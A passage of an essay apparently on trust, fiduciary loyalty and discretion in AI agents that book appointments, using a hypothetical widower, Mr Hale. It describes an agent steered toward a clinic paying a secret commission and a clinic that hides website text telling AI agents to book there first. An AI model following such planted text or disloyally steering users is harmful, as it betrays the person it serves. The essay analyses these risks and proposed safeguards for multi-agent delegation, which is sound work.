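Suppose nobody gave that instruction. The company adjusted the agent to increase its own income, and the agent gradually came to favour Northgate. An investigator might find no disloyal motive in any employee or in the machine. Fiduciary law works well here because it forbids the secret commission itself, so the company would be in breach even if Northgate had been the best clinic in town.

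The arrangement also fails Baier's moral test, because it depends on Mr Hale not knowing why the agent prefers Northgate. He is unlikely to find out or to sue over 60. A hundred thousand patients who each lost 60 would lose six million in total, but hardly any would have reason to hire a lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators to act as well, and companies to report harmful incidents.

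In the last version there is no commission. The agent picks Northgate because it has the earliest appointment. Mr Hale's wife died there, as several of his old emails mention, and he would gladly have waited a month to go elsewhere. The company was loyal and kept his secrets, and it may have tested its product thoroughly, but the agent still handled badly something he left to it.

### Discretion without a person

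The view that Mr Hale really trusted the makers fits the commission well but the last booking poorly. The company decided whom to take money from, but it didn't decide to send a widower back to the place where his wife died. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot imagine every way people will use an assistant. They add that whoever trains the underlying model controls it but cannot foresee every application, while the deployer may have no access to the model's workings.

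One reply is that the makers exercise discretion in advance, when they decide how cautious the agent will be, what it may read, and when it must ask. Cheong and colleagues point out that a provider shapes an AI agent's reasoning from the inside, through training, which no employer can do to an employee. On this view, the booking company resembles a hospital that forms its nurses' characters as well as hiring them. If an agent books insensitively, the company should have built one that checks first.

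This is a good reason to hold the company responsible, which may often be right even when nobody there could have foreseen the mistake. A hospital can likewise be responsible for a nurse's error. But being responsible for a decision is different from making it. If Nora had been arranging the appointment, the hospital's good policies would have helped, but Mr Hale would still have needed her to notice the emails and see what they meant. The company can't do this for him, because nobody there has thought about him individually.

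A trustee needs to understand why something matters when the choices left to it depend on those reasons. Here the choice depended on Mr Hale's reasons, and only the agent was in a position to take them into account. If it can understand them well enough, the machine itself has some of what he needs from a trustee, whether or not we call his attitude to it trust. If it can't, he has given discretion to a company that passes it on to something unable to use it well. Either way, we still need to ask how good the machine's judgment is, even if we trust its makers.

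Outsiders can make this worse. Northgate might hide a line on its website telling visiting AI agents to book there first. Agents still have trouble distinguishing their user's instructions from other text they read, so the clinic could influence the choice without paying anyone. The company might be at fault for weak defences, but neither it nor the developer would have intended the disloyal result.

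### Delegation from one machine to another

People become further removed from decisions when agents pass work on to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which Google DeepMind researchers released in February, proposes a framework for such delegation. It defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can carry out a task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent". This makes trust a prediction, as it is on the risk-assessment views, but one that covers what the delegator intends as well as what the instructions state.

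Their main safeguard is to delegate only what someone can verify. If a task is too subjective or complex to check, the system should split it into smaller tasks until it can check each one. It might split Mr Hale's request into finding clinics that treat wounds, confirming their prices, and comparing their earliest appointments. Each agent would receive only the permissions its task requires, so the one confirming prices would never see his medical history. In high-stakes areas such as health care, access would last only as long as the task, and a person might have to approve it.

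Suppose Mr Hale's agent passes the search to a second agent, which asks a third to check appointments. His agent may be unable to monitor the third. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that the second agent should monitor the third and send back a signed report, while an outside body certifies that the second monitors properly. If something goes wrong, investigators can see which agent vouched for what. That information would form part of the record that Cheong and colleagues say courts will need.

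However, the signatures would not reveal every conflict of interest. The second agent could truthfully certify that Northgate treats wounds, charges its advertised price and has an opening on Thursday, while the agent's owner collects 40 for recommending it. Every check would pass because none of them tested whether a better clinic was available. Someone has to add that test, and the agent's owner has a reason not to. So the framework would work better alongside a duty of loyalty than as a substitute for one.

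It deals with the problem of discretion partly by giving machines less of it. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to specify what counts as success and to give feedback along the way. They also doubt that people should ever let fully autonomous agents make moral decisions, given how poor present agents are at making them. If the agent had shown Mr Hale a list of clinics, he would have crossed out Northgate at once. That would have prevented the mistake, because he would have kept the decision instead of entrusting it to the agent.

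He could not keep every decision without doing most of the work himself. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this, and want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to ask about. Such an agent might have asked Mr Hale whether he minded going to Northgate. But it would first have had to connect a routine booking with some old emails about his wife. No verification rule requires that, and nobody at the company is reading his emails, so noticing the connection is still up to the agent.
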